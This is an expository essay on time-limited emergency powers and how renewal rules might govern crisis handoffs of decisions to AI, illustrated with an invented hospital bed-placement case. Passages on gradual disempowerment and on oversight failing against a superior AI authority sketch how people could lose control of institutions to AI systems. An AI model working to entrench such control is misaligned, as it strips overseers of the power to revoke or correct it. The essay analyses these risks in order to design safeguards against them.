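# Emergency powers that expire, and whether they can govern the handing of decisions to AI in a crisis

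## Emergency powers and the handing of decisions to AI

An emergency power is one that a government, agency or official holds because of a crisis and would not have in ordinary times. For example, a health minister may be allowed to close schools by decree during an epidemic, or the police to hold suspects without the usual evidence after a bombing. Such a power is also called an emergency grant, a term that emphasizes that somebody gave the power and expects it back. Written constitutions usually provide for these grants, and much of the debate about them concerns how they end.

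In a crisis, governments can now turn to AI systems as well as to ministers and generals. An emergency handoff is an emergency grant under which an AI system takes over some or all of a decision that people used to make. Reversion is the return of that decision to the people and procedures that had it before the crisis. Constitutional designers have worked out several ways to make officials give power back, but it is much less clear whether they would bring about reversion when an AI system holds the power.

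### Why states want these powers and fear them

The most obvious reason for emergency powers is speed. A legislature may need weeks to pass a law, while an epidemic can double in days. Some measures also depend on secrecy, because attackers would learn from an open debate where the hole in a power company's network is. And nobody can write detailed rules for a danger that nobody has imagined. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) explains that this pushes drafters towards very broad wording, since any limit they write may remove the tool that the government turns out to need. Article 16 of the French Constitution follows that logic by letting the president take whatever measures the circumstances require, with none ruled out.

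Writing after the attacks of September 11, Ackerman added another reason for emergency powers. He argued that terrorists can kill on a huge scale but cannot replace the government, and that after an attack the state needs to act visibly so that frightened citizens see it is back in control. He called this the reassurance function. Announcing a new AI system at a press conference could serve this function whether or not the system works.

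Ackerman warns that emergency measures "have a habit of continuing well beyond their time of necessity". President de Gaulle invoked Article 16 in 1961 against an attempted military insurrection in Algeria. Ackerman thinks this was a fair use of it, but de Gaulle kept it in force for months after the putsch had failed. In Germany, the broad emergency provisions of the Weimar Constitution helped the Nazis take power, and the drafters of the present constitution wrote much tighter ones. Even in an emergency, the state may hold a person without a judicial hearing for at most four days.

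A second worry is that once emergency powers exist, officials will use them for moderate problems that ordinary law could have handled. Ackerman sums this up as "If you build it, they will come". He took the worry seriously but still supported emergency powers, provided that each renewal required a larger majority than the last. In responding to terrorism, he was more concerned that government would become too strong in the long run than that it would be too weak in the short run.

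### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman dictatorship is the oldest well-known emergency power designed to be handed back. After the Romans expelled their last king, by tradition in 509 BC, they gave supreme power to two consuls, who served for one year and could veto each other. This guarded against a new tyrant but left the city open to deadlock, so in extreme danger a consul could name a dictator. On the traditional account, the dictator could not appoint himself, received a stated task, and served for at most six months, with no renewal. Custom required him to resign as soon as he had finished the task.

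The legal theorist Lukas van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, dates the first dictatorship to 501 BC and counts 87 more up to the defeat of Carthage in 202 BC, twelve of them while Hannibal was in Italy. No other magistrate could veto the dictator, but the consuls and other magistrates kept their offices and, formally, their powers. The officials who normally ran Rome were therefore still in office when the dictator stepped down.

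The Roman dictatorship was probably not as clear a model of legal restraint as later admirers, from Machiavelli to the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, made it out to be. Following the legal historian Marc de Wilde, van den Berge argues that the restraints on a dictator were informal rather than legal. Even the six-month limit fits the recorded practice badly, and the historian Livy, writing centuries later, has one dictator object to it as unorthodox. Dictators seem to have given up their power because Romans shared a strong expectation that a decent man would do so.

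After 202 BC the dictatorship fell out of use for 120 years. Rome's wars had moved overseas, where provincial governors already commanded without a colleague to veto them, so their regular post had taken over much of the dictator's work. When the general Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC, few of the old expectations still constrained its holder. Julius Caesar took the office four times and ended as dictator for life. Machiavelli blamed the two men's ambition and their armies' loyalty, not the office itself. A true dictator, he wrote, served for a limited time and could not take authority away from the senate or the people, but both limits failed once a man with an army chose to ignore them.

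### How much of a decision the AI system has

Unlike a Roman dictator, who took full command, an AI system can take over part of a decision. The level of delegation describes how much of the decision it has taken over.

| Level of delegation | What people still do | Crisis example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system advises | They decide, with its forecast or ranking as one input | In a flood, the system predicts which districts will go under first, and the mayor decides whom to evacuate |
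| It proposes a default | They accept or change each proposal before it takes effect | After an earthquake, the system drafts the day's list of buildings to search, and a rescue chief signs it or alters it |
| It acts unless a person objects | They can stop an action within a set time | In a missile attack, the system fires at an incoming missile unless an operator cancels |
| It acts alone | They learn of the action afterwards | In a cyberattack, the system cuts infected computers off from a hospital's network within seconds |

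An AI system can have more autonomy in practice than the rules give it. A rescue chief who knows the town and has an hour to review the system's list is making a decision. If the same chief has four hundred entries to sign before breakfast, the system has in effect acted alone, and the signature shows only that someone was present. Time pressure, which defines most crises, pushes a handoff toward greater AI autonomy without anyone amending an order. Reversion can also be partial, since a system that acted alone in the worst weeks may go back to giving advice.

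### An invented case: the bed-placement desk

In this invented case, a regional desk finds hospital beds for patients. It employs 120 coordinators, who each place 25 patients a week, for a weekly total of 3,000. The work is mostly telephone calls and judgment. A coordinator reads the notes, weighs a long ambulance ride against a better ward, and learns over the years which head nurses keep a bed in reserve.

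Then an epidemic arrives, and the region issues an emergency order that hands the placements to an AI system. The system reads the bed counts and patient records of every hospital at once, and it places all 3,000 patients. Because the system acts alone, the region can send most of its coordinators to vaccination centres, which are short of staff. If the order let the system only advise, the region would still need those coordinators on the telephone.

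When the order lapses, the placements go back to the desk, which works only if coordinators are still there to make them. At the old pace, each coordinator who has left by then means 25 patients a week with nobody to place them.

### Using AI in an emergency and restraining it in one

The order in the invented case is an emergency power to use AI. Much of the public discussion in 2026 has instead concerned emergency powers to stop or limit AI systems that a government considers dangerous. California published recommendations for such powers in November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A bipartisan bill in Congress would give the Department of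 Homeland Security a similar power over systems capable of "catastrophic harm", as reported in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Emergency powers over AI raise the familiar fear that officials will keep them. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that worry about AI catastrophe may make such powers normal before any emergency has occurred. With emergency powers to use AI, the difficulty is taking a decision back from a system that people have come to rely on. The two kinds of power can conflict. If a state ordered the shutdown of the model behind the bed-placement system, the region would have to place 3,000 patients a week by hand, starting the next morning. A government that has handed many decisions to AI in emergencies will therefore find it harder to use its own shutdown power.

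### Why a handoff made in a crisis might last

Crises remove the things that normally slow the adoption of AI. In an ordinary year, the region would put the bed-placement system out to tender, run it alongside the coordinators for some months, negotiate with their union, and explain to patients what was about to change. Each step gives someone a chance to say no, which matters because placing 3,000 patients a week when there are too few beds comes close to deciding who gets care, ordinarily a matter for public policy. An emergency order can skip all of these steps, for good reasons, and the region then owns a working system that never went through them. After the epidemic, the steps will happen only if someone insists on them, and by then the system is already running and the alternative costs money.

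This connects emergency handoffs to the broader argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people could lose control of their own institutions without any sudden takeover. The paper starts from the view that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. They do so because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need human labour and thought to function. A government, for example, needs taxpayers, and it needs officials and soldiers who can question or refuse an order. The paper argues that if AI systems replace these people, both mechanisms weaken, and the system follows any bad incentives it already has more efficiently. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when economic power buys political influence. Eventually people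 can no longer meaningfully affect outcomes, and perhaps cannot regain control.

The authors expect the loss to come from "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts", not from any single handoff. The motives for these shifts are ordinary, since states compete with one another, machines are cheaper than clerks, and software does not refuse orders. They regard limits on AI as mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. An emergency fits this account well, since it can produce dozens of small transfers in a month. But the account is theoretical, supported by analogies such as oil states that need little tax and listen less to their citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The scenarios also require most of the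 small transfers to stay in place. Whether they would depends on institutions, so the record of emergency powers is relevant.

The view that a crisis handoff to AI can be limited like any other emergency power has substantial support. Rome gave one man command of its armies dozens of times and got it back. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates, and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that this works because the legislature can watch the bank, judge its results and revoke its mandate. Rost thinks the arrangement breaks down when the agent understands its principal far better than the principal understands it. That concern is about superintelligent authority, though, and a region can use waiting times and deaths to judge a system that assigns hospital beds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that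 delegation alone does not lead to permanent disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

An emergency handoff has an advantage over the gradual adoption that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It comes with an order, a date and a responsible official, so there is something definite to revoke. If its makers have it under control, the AI system is also a safer holder of emergency powers than Caesar was, in that it has no army and no ambition.

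The comparison with Rome is weaker when it comes to the people who are supposed to take the power back. The consuls stayed in office while the dictator served and kept doing much of their usual work, whereas the coordinators in the invented case went to the vaccination centres. A statute can end the AI system's authority over hospital beds on a named day, but the region may still be in operational lock-in, meaning that doing the work without the system would cause more disruption or expense than the region will accept.

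## Expiry dates and renewal votes that get harder to win

An expiry date, or sunset clause, is the simplest way to end an emergency grant of power on a named day. The grant lapses unless it is renewed, so the people who want to keep it must find a majority, rather than the people who want to repeal it. But a government with a safe majority can renew the grant every time, and after a few renewals hardly anyone notices the vote.

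A constitution could forbid repeated renewal, as Poland's does. It lets the president declare an emergency for up to ninety days and the lower house extend it once, by sixty. The emergency must end after 150 days, even if the danger continues. Ackerman thought this a bad mistake, because a government still facing a real danger on day 151 would be tempted to continue the emergency illegally. He preferred to allow repeated renewals, each requiring a larger majority than the last, a system he called the "supermajoritarian escalator".

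### The schedule

Under Ackerman's proposal, the executive may act alone only until the legislature can meet and consider the emergency, which means one week if the legislature is sitting and at most two if it is not. A simple majority can then sustain the emergency for two or three months. The first two-month extension after that needs 60 percent, the second needs 70 percent, and every later one needs 80 percent. The emergency lapses if a vote fails or the legislature doesn't hold one.

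The table applies this to a 100-seat chamber that is in session when an attack occurs on 1 January, assuming every member votes and the first extension lasts two months.

| Date of vote | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 51 | 50 |
| 8 March | 60 | 41 |
| 8 May | 70 | 31 |
| 8 July | 80 | 21 |
| 8 September, and every two months after | 80 | 21 |

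In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) predicted that the rule would end emergencies within six or eight months "except in the most awful circumstances". On this calendar, they would end at the July or September vote.

A government that lost in July might try to declare a new emergency the next morning and start again at 51 votes. A footnote in the original proposal rules this out. After a lapse, the threshold comes down only as fast as it went up, so a new emergency would need 80 votes at first, 70 after two months, 60 after four, and a simple majority only after six.

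### Why a rising majority should end an emergency

Ackerman makes several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. The most modest is that frequent votes mark the emergency as provisional. Every two months, ministers have to explain again why they still need the power, and the press and public get another chance to disagree.

Frequent votes by simple majority would achieve that much. To justify the rising threshold, Ackerman argues that the wrong done by an emergency grows with time, since six months of detention damages a person's life far more than a week does. His own scheme weakens this argument, because it requires the government to produce ordinary evidence against each detainee after 45 or 60 days. His better argument is that if a bare majority keeps approving emergency powers, people stop thinking of them as extraordinary.

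Ackerman's proposal relies mainly on his prediction that modern societies are too divided for 80 percent of a legislature to stay together for long. He allows one exception, for repeated, devastating terrorist attacks. The prediction also depends on the party system, since a party with more than 80 percent of the seats could keep renewing emergency powers on its own indefinitely. South Africa, the first country to adopt a rule of this kind, never requires more than 60 percent.

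A governing party can also use an emergency in an election, campaigning as the nation's protector and calling its opponents soft. Under the escalator, it needs those opponents' votes to prolong the emergency, so they can refuse if it serves only the campaign. If they agree, the government can hardly claim to be saving the country alone.

Ackerman also expects the rule to make emergencies milder while they last, because a president who will need 70 votes in May has a reason to restrain the police in February.

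Finally, Ackerman thinks the schedule makes it politically safer for nervous legislators to oppose renewal later. In January the emergency will be approved whatever they do, so civil libertarians can vote for it to prove that they take terrorism seriously. By July they can say that they have supported it several times and that enough is enough. As evidence that such legislators exist, he cites a scorecard that the American Civil Liberties Union compiled from fifteen issues in the Congress of 2001 and 2002. On 80 percent of them, 115 members of the House took the union's side. The House has 435 seats, so 88 members could defeat a renewal that needed 80 percent. The scorecard suggests that there were enough potential dissenters, but it doesn't show how they would have voted six months into an emergency.

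### Giving the opposition the information

Renewal votes that get harder to win give the executive a new reason to keep secrets. A prime minister who needs only the votes of party loyalists can survive a newspaper story about innocent detainees, but one who also needs opposition votes may decide it is safest to classify the information before it gets out.

Ackerman would put the opposition in charge of oversight. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that supervise the emergency, and the governing party would choose the chair from three opposition nominees. If one party held the presidency and another controlled the legislature, the party without the presidency would lead oversight. The executive would have to give these committees complete and immediate access to all documents. Before each renewal vote, the committee would report to the whole legislature, in secret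 session if necessary, and decide how much to publish.

He expects the opposition to use this power sensibly. It has no interest in hiding the government's embarrassments, but if it published everything, the government would accuse it of helping terrorists. His view has some support from Germany and Britain, where opposition members already chair many parliamentary committees.

### The emergencies Ackerman had in mind

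Ackerman designed this scheme specifically for detention on much weaker evidence than the law normally requires, in response to episodic terrorism. By that he meant attacks like those of September 11, which are rare, but not so rare that courts have decades between them to correct their mistakes. He did not expect any legal design to hold under years of continuous violence.

Ackerman also rejected what he called the existential rationale, the traditional view that emergency powers exist to save a state whose survival is threatened. On that view, survival comes before concern about liberty ten years from now. He thought this reasoning could not excuse a state that is certain to survive the attack, so he could accept a rule that lets 21 members in 100 end the powers. He left open whether the rule would suit a war.

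He treated natural disasters and epidemics separately, as cases for relief. Quarantine also restricts liberty, but the public pities quarantined people as unlucky neighbours, while it hates terrorist suspects. He was therefore content for relief laws to aim mainly at speed.

### The exchange with Tribe and Gudridge

Tribe and Gudridge (2004) argued against the proposal in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, published in the same volume of the *Yale Law Journal*. They doubted that a burst of sweeping power stops terrorists, because much of the useful work is dull, such as collating information, and calls for narrow, permanent powers. They also disputed that six months was short, since an attack every five years would put the country in a state of emergency for a tenth of the time.

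Ackerman replied that one attack makes another more likely, because a group able to carry out one has probably prepared others before security tightened. He added that the security services then need weeks to find the real conspirators among their suspects. Tribe and Gudridge saw no sign that the months after an attack are more dangerous than any others. Neither side had more than a handful of cases as evidence.

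Another objection, from Tribe and Gudridge, is to the voting rule itself. They drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on how people hide their doubts when everyone around them seems to agree, and how like-minded groups drift towards extremes. Repeated deliberation and supermajority rules may both make this worse. Ackerman answered that legislators are not like jurors, who are new to decision-making and shut in a room together. He added that if supermajority rules made legislators rush to agree, the two-thirds rule for overriding a presidential veto should make overrides easier, which nobody believes.

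That is a fair answer to the fear that the rule would create support for an emergency, but it is less convincing about support that already exists. Ackerman himself imagines a first vote of 99 to 1. From there, 20 members would have to change sides before the vote falls short of even the 80 percent threshold, and group pressure is a good reason to think they might not. Tribe and Gudridge admitted that no one could know in advance.

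They also asked who would decide what the emergency powers are. A list written in calm times may not fit the crisis, while one written in the days after an attack would reflect panic. Ackerman preferred to write the list early. He thought it could include curfews, evacuations and checkpoints around reservoirs, but not government disinformation, which would mislead the minority whose votes the scheme relies on. He found surveillance hard to classify, and thought that deleting the data afterwards would solve only part of the problem.

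The most important objection for AI is that emergency habits spread outside the official emergency. Tribe and Gudridge argued that this happens despite sunset clauses, which make people feel safe just when they should be watchful. They cite a county law library in Illinois that turned a man away for lacking suitable photo identification. A federal court upheld the library's policy in 2003, partly because of September 11. Ackerman pointed out that this happened without an emergency constitution, so it was not evidence against one. His logic was right, but an expiry date would not have changed the library's rule either.

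They also predicted that each new attack would discredit the existing framework and lead to one with fewer protections. Ackerman thought that public hearings after each emergency would counter this by giving a platform to the people it had harmed. But he conceded that a frightened majority might repeal the scheme or pass extra laws to get around it. He proposed enacting it in the United States as an ordinary statute, which later legislation could undo without the 80 percent vote that a renewal would need.

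### Breaking the law openly

*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) questions the belief that a state can keep its emergency measures apart from its ordinary rules, which Gross elsewhere calls the "assumption of separation". If that belief is wrong, any legal emergency power will spread into normal law, however short its term.

Under his extra-legal model, an official who thinks that only an unlawful act will prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must admit to it. The public then decides whether to ratify the act or let the law punish the official. Because officials can't be sure of the verdict beforehand, they think hard before acting. The law doesn't change, and the next government gets no precedent to use.

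Ackerman thought this far too dangerous after a terrorist attack. Officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue have every reason to keep the public frightened, because frightened people will ratify what the officials did. He wanted the legislature to review the powers while officials were using them.

Gross's model would also work poorly for an emergency handoff. Suppose a health official unlawfully gives the bed-placement desk's work to an AI system. The official risks prosecution for that one decision, but nobody takes a comparable risk over the 3,000 placements that follow each week. A conviction a year later would punish the official but would not bring back any of the coordinators. And if the system had worked well, voters might forgive the official, and the region could take their forgiveness as permission to keep the system.

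### What the legislature would vote on

With detention, it is fairly clear what ends when a renewal fails, but an emergency handoff of decisions to AI could come up for renewal in at least four forms.

Voting on the emergency as a whole is closest to Ackerman's plan. The legal scholar David Cole had objected that different powers need different time limits. Ackerman insisted on a single vote, even if it meant scrapping expensive new controls around the nation's reservoirs after two months. He argued that with many separate votes, members could hide their responsibility and agencies could lobby for their favourite powers. A single vote has a bigger drawback with AI. If hospitals could not yet manage without the bed-placement system, members might renew every other handoff just to keep that one.

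If the legislature voted on a named system, the region could get round a defeat by installing a new version or switching supplier. Voting on the task would prevent this, because any system that placed patients would need approval. But a vote on the task alone would not distinguish a system that advises the coordinators from one that has replaced them. The vote should therefore cover both the task and the highest level of delegation permitted, for example "patient placement, acting alone, until 8 March".

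This makes it possible to delegate less to the AI as the required majority rises. It makes more sense to start the rise later for milder levels of delegation than to use one schedule for all of them. Under a single schedule, the system might act alone after the January vote and only advise by July, when the threshold reached 80 percent. The mildest use of AI would then, perversely, face the highest hurdle. This invented schedule for a 100-seat chamber uses later starts for the milder levels.

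| Date of vote | Acts alone | Acts unless a person objects | Proposes a default | Advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 8 March | 60 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 8 May | 70 | 60 | 51 | 51 |
| 8 July | 80 | 70 | 60 | 51 |
| 8 September | 80 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

A government with 65 reliable votes could keep the system acting alone until May. It would then have to let coordinators object to placements, from July have them approve each one, and from September use the system only for advice. Decisions would return to the coordinators in stages, without the sudden stop that Ackerman disliked in the Polish rule. The region would also know roughly when it needed staff. If each coordinator can check 75 proposed placements a week, the region needs 40 coordinators by July and all 120 by September, when they make the decisions themselves again.

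The arrangement fails if coordinators sign the proposals unread, like the rescue chief with four hundred entries to read before breakfast. It is also useless for work that people cannot do in time. For example, a system that isolates infected computers within seconds could not stop the attack if it worked more slowly, so lowering its level of delegation amounts to switching it off.

Ackerman's information rule would also need strengthening. An opposition committee with complete access to documents would learn little from them if none of its members could judge how the system performs. In the extreme case that worries Rost, overseers cannot evaluate an AI authority at all, and the usual checks fail together, including periodic reauthorization. For a system that allocates hospital beds, the committee could have experienced coordinators independently place a random sample of patients before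 each vote, then compare their placements with the system's.

### Where the argument assumes that stopping is cheap

When a detention emergency ends, the state can release the people it has no ordinary grounds to hold. The police and criminal courts have kept working throughout, so nobody has to rebuild them. Even with the reservoir controls in Ackerman's example, the only loss is money already spent. But when an emergency handoff to AI ends, someone has to take over the AI's work the next day.

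Ackerman told his critics that an 80 percent majority for renewal would not last, because politicians would soon tire of facing angry constituents, including detainees released after 45 days. But a patient whom an AI system sent to a worse hospital may never find out that another bed was free. The hospitals get a faster service and the treasury pays less in wages, so support for the system could last much longer than support for detention.

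Legislators would also find it much harder to justify a vote against renewal. A member can easily vote against detention in July by saying that the danger has passed and normal law can resume, but a member who votes against the bed-placement system has to say who will place 3,000 patients the following week. The opposition's veto against electoral abuse also becomes harder to use, because the 21 members who use it will take the blame for any delays.

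Harder renewal votes are expected to encourage mild use of a power, but with AI they may even do the opposite. Needing 80 votes to renew detention powers gives a minister reason to detain fewer people, whereas a minister seeking 80 votes for an AI system could win them by closing the coordinators' desk. Ackerman's claim that regular votes mark a power as provisional holds up better, because it requires only an expiry date and a debate.

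Ackerman's reasoning fits some handoffs well. Suppose that after an attack the police use an AI system to choose which suspects to detain. The harm falls on a minority whom the public fears, and if the police still have their investigators, they can easily stop using the system. Bed placement falls under his category of relief measures, for which he worried less about abuse and wanted the law to favour speed.

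## How expiry and renewal rules have worked in practice

No country has tried Ackerman's full schedule, but many have simpler rules under which an emergency power lapses unless somebody renews it. Most of these rules have a poor record. In November 2026 the United States had 51 national emergencies in force. Each would expire within a year unless renewed, yet the oldest had lasted 47 years.

### The National Emergencies Act before and after 1983

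In 1973 a special committee of the US Senate found four outdated emergencies still in effect, as Little recounts for History.com. One was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, another dated from Truman's presidency, and Nixon had declared the other two. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones.

To declare an emergency, the president sends Congress a proclamation and publishes it in the government's official journal. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the proclamation has legal effect only if the president specifies which statutory powers the government will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

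Renewal therefore requires no vote. As its main check, the Act let Congress end any emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. It also required each house to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency, but Congress largely ignored this requirement.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the government had allowed an immigrant, Jagdish Chadha, to stay in the country, but the House of Representatives overruled that decision by its own vote. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. The same reasoning ruled out the main check in the National Emergencies Act, which let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution that the president could not veto. Congress replaced it with a joint resolution,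 which a president can veto. Ending an emergency that the president wants to keep now takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

Congress ran into this obstacle in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall it had refused to fund. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two thirds. The Act lets 34 senators keep an emergency going for as long as the president wants it, whereas Ackerman's schedule would eventually let 21 members of a 100-seat chamber end one.

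### Fifty-one emergencies and a recent surge

Most of the standing emergencies are foreign sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president block dealings with foreign countries or people in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat". In 2019 a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 33 emergencies in force, 30 of them IEEPA sanctions and most of those fairly uncontroversial. The total of 51 is therefore a poor measure of how many exceptional rules Americans live under at home.

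A yearly expiry date achieves little when the holder of the power can renew it alone, as US national emergencies show. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists each declaration and what became of it. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive measures of a 2003 emergency concerning Iraq but left the emergency in place, and it was still being renewed in May 2026. In 2018 the government issued its renewal notice for a 1995 emergency over Iran two months late. The emergency had technically lapsed, but the government kept renewing it as before.

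Presidents have also declared emergencies to keep regulations in force after the ordinary law behind them expired. Congress repeatedly let its export control statute expire, and each time the president declared an emergency to continue the controls. Six of the declarations on the list, from 1983 to 2001, are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". The last was still in force in 2026.

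Emergency declarations have become much more frequent since January 2025. Presidents had declared about seven per four-year term since 1981, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. Goitein reports in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term, while President Biden declared 11 in four years. Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's national security work, argues that almost all of Trump's nine were meant to get around Congress on matters such as energy, tariffs and immigration.

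*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) uses a different measure, counting executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies", excluding those based on IEEPA. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued roughly as many of these as any earlier president this century had issued in four or eight years. At that pace, he would issue six and a half times as many over the full term as in an average term. Diamond thinks the figures are probably too low, because they miss agencies' own use of emergency powers, deployments of the National Guard and deportations under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. But a word search can also overstate the trend, since one emergency may produce several orders, and the projection assumes that an unusually busy first year will be repeated. Even without the first month, Trump was on pace to pass the combined total of Obama,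 Biden and his own first term.

Courts have been more willing to limit what presidents can do in an emergency than to end one. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) notes that the ruling left the law's sanctions powers intact. The emergency Trump had declared over trade deficits to justify the tariffs also remained in force, and he renewed it on 24 March. Judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question that is not for them to decide. Diamond adds that nearly 100 statutory provisions require only a declaration, so there may be no further condition for a court to enforce.

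### Israel's yearly vote

Requiring the legislature to renew an emergency doesn't guarantee that the emergency will end. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948, within days of its founding, and has never ended it. Since the 1990s a basic law has limited each declaration to a year. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, can then renew it by a simple majority, and has done so every time.

War is part of the explanation, since Israeli governments argue that the country has faced a continuous threat. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* adds that some legal directives are valid only while a state of emergency exists. Voting against renewal would therefore also end those directives, including any that have little to do with security. Voting no becomes harder every year that parliament leaves such rules in place. The yearly vote was supposed to make members reconsider the emergency, but Johnson describes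 it as increasingly routine.

### South Africa's 60 percent vote, and a law without one

South Africa has a rule much closer to Ackerman's. Under section 37 of its constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last no more than three months and requires a public debate first. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60 percent, or 240 of the 400 seats.

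The COVID-19 pandemic did not test this rule, because the government never declared a state of emergency. Instead, on 15 March 2020, it declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act of 2002. A state of disaster lapses after three months, but a minister can extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice, with no vote in parliament and no limit on the number of extensions. The government kept extending it this way until April 2022. Under the Act, it confined people to their homes and banned the sale of alcohol and tobacco.

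The choice of law mattered because the governing African National Congress held only 230 seats. If the government had declared a state of emergency on the same day and used the longest extensions allowed, it would have needed ten opposition votes in July 2020. To keep the emergency in force until April 2022, it would have had to win a 60 percent vote seven times.

The government had a defensible reason to avoid section 37. A state of emergency allows it to suspend some constitutional rights, whereas in a state of disaster the whole bill of rights still applies and courts can test each measure against it. In 2020 the High Court in Pretoria relied on this difference when it dismissed a challenge by an opposition party, the Freedom Front Plus. But section 37 requires a demanding vote only for the strongest powers, so it doesn't constrain a government that can manage with weaker ones. Many governments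 would accept a little less power to avoid needing the opposition's support.

### Hungary's 15-day limit

Before the pandemic, Hungary's constitution had one of the strictest expiry rules in Europe. During a "state of danger", the government could issue decrees that overrode ordinary laws, but each expired after 15 days unless parliament approved an extension. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján (2025), in *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)*, describe how the government and its parliamentary majority got rid of that limit.

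Hungary's government declared a state of danger in March 2020, although the relevant clause didn't mention pandemics. At the end of the month, parliament passed an enabling act that approved extensions in advance for as long as the emergency lasted, so decrees could be extended without separate votes. Parliament could still withdraw this permission, but the governing parties held two thirds of the seats. Parliament remained in session throughout, so it had time to vote on extensions.

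In June 2020 parliament repealed the enabling act and ended the state of danger. At the same time, it passed a 410-article law that wrote several emergency provisions into ordinary law. The government also declared a six-month "epidemic alert", which it could extend as often as it thought necessary and kept extending until December 2022. When a later state of danger expired, the government declared another on the same day.

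By then the majority was rewriting the constitution. One amendment let the government declare a state of danger because of a war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country, and the government used it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Another reorganized the emergency system. For threats to internal order, it limited the first declaration to 30 days and required the votes of two thirds of all members to extend it. The governing parties already had that many votes. Ackerman had warned that his own rule would fail against a party with more than 80 percent of the seats. Hungary's governing parties needed only two thirds to extend such an emergency or to change the rules for extending it.

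From 2020 to 2024 the government issued more than a thousand emergency decrees, typically with no official justification. Among other things, they imposed a special tax on hop-on-hop-off buses, set rules on wine production and limited teachers' right to strike. The Constitutional Court kept working but upheld the pandemic decrees it reviewed. It began to apply a stricter test only in 2024, in two decisions.

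A parliament can also make emergency powers permanent without Hungary's kind of one-party dominance. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency for 12 days and then renewed it for two years. Just before it expired in 2017, parliament moved several of its measures into ordinary law, so the police kept much of the power it had given them. Johnson reports that these measures included security perimeters, the closure of places of worship and warrantless restrictions on people's movements.

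### Comparing constitutions on paper

The countries in this section are prominent cases, which tend to be bad ones. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared emergency rules more systematically in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018). They built an Index of Emergency Powers from the texts of constitutions around the world, about nine in ten of which contain emergency provisions. The index covers how easily an executive can declare an emergency and how much additional power it gains by doing so.

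They then used the index in a study of natural disasters, *More Power to Government = More People Killed?*, which compared death tolls across countries while controlling for the severity of each disaster. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, the reverse of what they had expected. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to expand their power. The statistics can't prove this, because countries with weak public services might both write stronger emergency clauses and protect people less well from floods.

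An index of this kind also can't show whether a government will follow the text. In early 2020, it would have recorded the 15-day limit in Hungary's constitution and the 60 percent vote in South Africa's, but neither rule constrained its government during the pandemic.

### Powers that lapsed as designed

Expiry dates sometimes end emergency powers as intended. In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not act. Goitein points out that none of the 137 statutory powers available in a national emergency covers the city's police. Congress passed no extension, and his control ended in September.

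This rule had several advantages over the yearly expiry in the National Emergencies Act. The president could not renew the power alone, and no other statute offered a substitute. The city still had its mayor, police chief and officers, so ordinary command could resume the morning after the power expired. The National Guard troops Trump had also sent to the city remained there under a separate authority.

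Some national emergencies have also run out. President Obama declared one over the H1N1 influenza pandemic in October 2009, and the Brennan Center found no sign of a renewal. By the emergency's first anniversary, the pandemic was over and the government had little use for the extra powers. A less convincing example is the emergency protecting Russian property connected with a nuclear disarmament deal. It expired in June 2013, but Obama had declared a new one a year earlier that protected the same property.

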